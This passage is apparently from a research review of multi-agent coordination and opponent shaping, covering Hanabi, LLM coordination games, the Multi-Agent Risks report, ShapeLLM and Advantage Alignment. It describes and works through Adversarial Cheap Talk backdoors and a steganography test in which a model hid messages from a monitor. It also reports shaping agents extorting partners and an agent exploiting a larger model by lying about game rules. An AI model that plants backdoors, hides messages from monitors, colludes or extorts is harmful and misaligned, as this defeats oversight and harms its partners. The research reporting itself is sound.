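Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The table gives average scores for 12 agents trained by each method. Some agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable.

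| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play with card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-Play with card prediction** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so they would not have revealed the problem. Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with Other-Play and 9.15 with self-play.

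Other-Play can still leave agents with an arbitrary choice. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score, so separately trained agents may learn different ones. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as the paper formalises it, but an arbitrary tie-break is the kind of convention that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid.

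Developers must also agree to use Other-Play, but if they do, differences in their code may matter little. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) compared 11 competent implementations in the cooperative game Yokai. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones.

### Coordinating with people and language models

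People don't train by Other-Play, so an agent that works with them has to fit their conventions. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes a FLAIR challenge that measures this in Hanabi. The team trained artificial stand-ins for human players on 147,621 games from an online Hanabi site, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play. Entrants may study only 3,079 of those games. Each entrant gets one evaluation of 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which stay on the organisers' servers so that nobody can train against them.

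In the two-player game, Off-Belief Learning did best of the initial entrants, without using human data. It trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. It averaged 21.04, compared with 22.76 for the stand-ins playing together. The best method that used the released games scored 19.41, and Other-Play scored 13.91. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, or 9.91 after reading a description of the human players' conventions, though it played only 100 games.

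All the human games came from players who use one family of strategies, so a high score shows only that an agent fits that community. Dizdarević and colleagues also left matches between the stand-ins and real people to future work.

Foerster's group has since tested whether newer language models can coordinate with each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. The team gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. If the players have not agreed what the light means, a guess based on it earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

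Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on to mean cat. In one failed game, its partner, GPT-5.2, read "on" as dog, and each model described its own reading as natural or usual in its reasoning. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but in only about 5% after Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was a copy of itself. It then turned the light on for either animal, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

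Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short set of written principles, including a warning against signals that an equivalent convention could replace. With these instructions, models from different developers consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but they also made models too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention as they played. Like Other-Play, the principles require developers to agree on something in advance.

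The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks includes a driving experiment on conflicting conventions. Models tuned to US and Indian rules for emergency vehicles failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. Even with so few runs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates are roughly 62–88% and 1–17%.

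The experiment shows that tuning models to different local rules can break coordination that worked before. It cannot show how often real cars would fail, because it covers one kind of situation and pairs rules from countries that drive on opposite sides of the road. Cars on the same road would normally follow the same country's rules. Clashes are more likely over conventions that no law specifies, such as which of two cars should back out of a narrow tunnel.

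## Foerster's talks, the Multi-Agent Risks report and tests on language models

Foerster has argued that opponent shaping matters well beyond games. On the TalkRL podcast in 2023, he said that "every deployed machine learning system becomes a multi agent learning problem", because people and other AI systems react to it and their behaviour ends up in someone's training data. His example was a road shared by Waymo and Tesla cars. If Tesla trains on what its cars record there, Waymo's driving will change how later Teslas drive a little. At the time, the shaping experiments behind this argument used small networks in simple games. Since 2025, researchers have also tested shaping on language models.

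### What Foerster has said about risks and remedies

In February 2024, Foerster gave a talk called *Opponent-Shaping and Interference in General-Sum Games* (2024) in an Oxford seminar series on ethics in AI. He had used the same title at the Cooperative AI summer school in 2023. The abstract lists LOLA's faults, including its need for access to the opponent's learning algorithm, and presents M-FOS as overcoming all of them. This slightly overstates the improvement, since M-FOS still took the opponent's exact policy as input in the prisoner's dilemma.

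On TalkRL, Foerster said that others would have a reason to adopt M-FOS because it exploits naive learners. He added that it cooperates with copies of itself, an empirical finding that no theory yet explained.

Foerster also worried about agents that cooperate too well. Agents that train together can develop private codes, and he imagined a fleet of self-driving cars using their indicators to gossip about people. Off-Belief Learning, a method that did well in the Hanabi challenge, prevents such codes from forming. Foerster suggested that something similar might one day ensure that language models' messages to each other can be taken literally. He proposed this as future work and reported no results.

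In a January 2025 interview, *Deep RL and the future of AI* (2025), April Cashin-Garbutt asked Foerster how his lab keeps its methods safe. He replied that its algorithms can only solve the tasks they train on, but that somebody could use them for nefarious purposes. He proposed publishing everything so that people who work on defences can study it, and called this "the only hope I have for AI safety in the long term". Attackers get the same code, so the policy works only if defenders make better use of it. The host's description of Metacast's *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025), a podcast interview from the following month, also presents him as a champion of open-source, decentralised AI development.

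### Interfering with a learner through messages alone

The "interference" in the title of the Oxford talk refers to a question at the end of Foerster's abstract about whether an agent can affect another's learning when it cannot act in the environment. Lu, Willi, Letcher and Foerster studied this in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*. In game theory, cheap talk means messages that carry no penalty for the sender and change neither the rewards nor the workings of the environment.

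Foerster described the set-up on TalkRL. A victim learns a task while observing the true state of its environment and extra bits that carry no information about the task. An adversary controls only those bits. The researchers used meta-learning to find a strategy for setting the bits, and the adversary could disrupt the victim's learning or greatly speed it up. It could also plant a backdoor during training and later use the bits to make the victim carry out a completely different policy.

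An invented learner shows how irrelevant bits can do all this. It sees a number *x*, which is either 1 or −1, and must learn to predict *x* itself. Its prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. All the weights start at 0, and after each example the learner changes every weight by 0.1 × its error × that weight's input. Without extra bits, the error shrinks by a tenth at each step. Now suppose that an adversary appends *k* bits and sets them all equal to *x*. Every weight then contributes to the correction, so each step multiplies the error by

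1 − 0.1(*k* + 1)

The error falls to 0 after one step with 9 bits, but with 25 bits the learner overshoots and its error grows by 60% at each step.

The 9 bits also give the adversary a backdoor. After training, all ten weights equal 0.1. If *x* is 1 and the adversary switches all 9 bits to −1, the learner predicts 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

A learner that kept a separate table entry for each combination of inputs would avoid this. During training the bits always match *x*, so they would not change how fast it learned, and switching them later would only lead it to an entry it had never trained. Foerster said he and his colleagues had proved that this kind of attack fails against table-based policies, given enough samples. Neural networks are vulnerable because what they learn in one situation changes their behaviour in others.

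Foerster's real-world examples were posts on Reddit, which developers may include in training data without checking, and stock market orders placed so far from the current price that they are cheap. A trader might use such orders to train rival algorithms to make money for the trader. These were illustrations. An attacker would first have to find a strategy that works on the real victim, the same obstacle M-FOS faces outside simulations.

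### Where the Multi-Agent Risks report places shaping

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025, sets out a broader scheme of what can go wrong between AI systems. Foerster is one of 12 "major contributors" among its 44 authors, though according to a note in the report, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim. The foundation also announced him as a contributor to its June 2025 seminar, *Exploring Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), but only Gillian Hadfield and Michael Dennis are listed as speakers.

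The scheme begins with three failure modes. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as in the driving experiment. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price-fixing. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating, but warn that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

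They then describe seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | Private information leads to deception, miscoordination or conflict |
| **Network effects** | Small changes in agents or their connections transform a whole group's behaviour |
| **Selection pressures** | Training, or users' choices between agents, favours undesirable behaviour |
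| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents miss out on mutual gains because they cannot make credible promises |
| **Emergent agency** | Harmless systems combine into a group with new goals or abilities |
| **Multi-agent security** | Groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weaknesses |

In the Multi-Agent Risks report, Hammond and colleagues list opponent shaping among the remedies for conflict and group it with methods by which agents give each other incentives to cooperate. Most of those methods involve a direct payment from one agent to another, whereas a shaper only needs to change how it plays. The report recommends scaling such incentive methods up to the most advanced models.

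Hammond and colleagues discuss extortion separately, as one of the dangers under conflict. Their examples are threats, such as revealing private information obtained through AI surveillance or hacking an AI system to limit its resources. They call for AI systems that neither extort others nor give in to extortion, but they do not connect this danger with the shaping methods they recommend two pages later. The M-FOS results show why the two are connected, because the same algorithm extorted or taught cooperation depending on its reward. Hammond and colleagues also doubt that changing agents' objectives will help much when self-interested companies develop the agents independently, and this doubt applies to the version of M-FOS that maximised everyone's average payoff.

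Successful shaping could also cause collusion. Two sellers play tit-for-tat at their customers' expense if they keep prices high and answer each other's price cuts with their own. The report cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that adopting pricing algorithms raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. It also describes an experiment on unwanted cooperation that didn't involve opponent shaping. Researchers had one language model hide messages to another in harmless-looking text while an equally capable model watched, and GPT-4's messages went undetected 26% of the time.

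At the time of writing, Hammond and colleagues saw no real transfer of opponent shaping to language models.

### ShapeLLM

Eight months later, in October 2025, Marta Emili Garcia Segura and two colleagues at University College London published what they believe was the first such test, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER. Language models lack SHAPER's kind of internal memory, so ShapeLLM puts the record of past play in the prompt:

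1. Two copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, play a repeated game. In each round, a player reads the rules and the previous moves, and answers with a single token such as "C" or "D".
2. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players cooperated.
3. After 20 rounds, the naive learner updates its parameters to increase its own reward.
4. After five of these episodes, the shaper updates its parameters to increase its total reward over all of them.

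In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows average rewards per round after training. The shaping results come from five runs per game.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
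| **Chicken** | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper** | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma imply that the victim cooperated in more than 99% of rounds while the shaper defected in about 97%. As with M-FOS, this goes beyond strict extortion. In matching pennies, the victim did not learn the simple defence of picking heads or tails at random, which averages 0 against any opponent. In Chicken, two naive learners always ended up with one driver swerving and the other going straight, and the shaper made sure it was the one going straight.

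The shaper sees more than its partner, so the researchers checked whether the extra information alone explained its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes from the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still learned to defect. In Chicken, the better-informed player won 2.60 to 1.38, but when the researchers changed the labels for its opponent's moves, it lost 1.00 to 3.00. The labels affected the opponent's initial behaviour, which decided who won.

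Shaping also worked against victims that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, these victims ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07. But the researchers trained a new shaper for each kind of victim and adjusted settings such as its learning rate to suit the game and the opponent. They then tested each shaper against the victim it had trained with, so the results don't show that a trained shaper could exploit an opponent it hadn't trained with.

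### Stag Hunt and the choice of reward

In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. In this version, both earn 4 if they hunt the stag together and 1 if they both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

If the other player hunts the stag with probability *q*, hunting the stag earns 4*q* and hunting a hare earns 1 + 2*q*. Hunting the stag is better only when *q* is above one half. If two naive learners both start with a probability below that, each learns to hunt the stag even less often. Nine of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, while every pair with a shaper settled on the stag. A selfish shaper is enough here because the outcome that earns it the most is also best for its partner.

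In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to change the shaper's rewards. They doubled its reward for mutual cooperation to 6 and left its partner's rewards unchanged. All the pairs then learned to cooperate. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects.

The payoffs explain the difference. With the bonus, the shaper does best by copying its partner. If the partner cooperates, the shaper gets 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the partner defects, it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it has an immediate reason to punish defection. With the summed payoff, the shaper earns 2 more by cooperating whatever its partner does, so it loses 2 each time it punishes. M-FOS took a similar loss when it maximised the average payoff, but still taught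 its partners to cooperate.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* acknowledges that its results come from one small model, single-token moves and games with two options per player. The victim also had to retrain repeatedly on only data from its games with the shaper. A company that pooled data from millions of conversations would greatly dilute any one partner's influence.

### Larger models and free conversation

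A group at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, has tested a larger model in a game that includes conversation. For *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, it trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. This method avoids LOLA's matrix of mixed derivatives. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the agent's usual play. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time *t*, A₁(*t*), with

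A₁(*t*) + βγ · A₂(*t*) · Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) A₁(*k*)

where the sum runs over all earlier times *k*. A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ discounts events further in the past, and β sets the strength of the shaping. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has been doing badly, training favours actions that hurt the partner. The agent learns to reciprocate, much as in tit-for-tat.

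In the Mila group's game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players each send one free-form message, then propose how many coins to take. If both always demand everything, they split the coins evenly and average 27.5 points per round. If they are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, they average 50.

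| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | Ordinary learner | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Trained on summed rewards** | Trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Trained on summed rewards** | Ordinary learner | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | Ordinary learner | 26.2 | 30.0 |
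| **Advantage Alignment** | Trained on summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from full cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. It also takes more than an even share from partners that cooperate unconditionally. When the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it, the new agent learned to cooperate.

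A much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did worse in the same test. The researchers froze it, set it to low reasoning effort and trained a 7-billion-parameter agent against it. After about 50 training steps, the smaller agent began to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. This was ordinary reinforcement learning, since the frozen model learned nothing, but it shows that a model can be exploited in conversation even when it isn't being trained.

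Advantage Alignment still needs the partner's advantages during training, which an independent rival would not supply. Two of the eight Qwen training runs ended in greedy play. All three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text.

A Google team removed the need for the partner to retrain. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* were small sequence models, not language models, and adapted to their partners within a single 100-round game. They played half their training games against each other and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner they faced, and learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. When the team told the agents which kind of partner they faced, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents learned to defect. Having to work out who they were playing made the agents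 adaptable enough to push each other towards cooperation.

Language models already adapt to what they read in a conversation, so they might be open to opponent shaping too. Greater size may not protect them. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models as seeker and hider against an opponent that models another agent's learning. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did worse in both roles than the 3-billion-parameter version, scoring −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, compared with −4.9 and −11.1. Asking models for more reasoning effort did not consistently improve results either. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.
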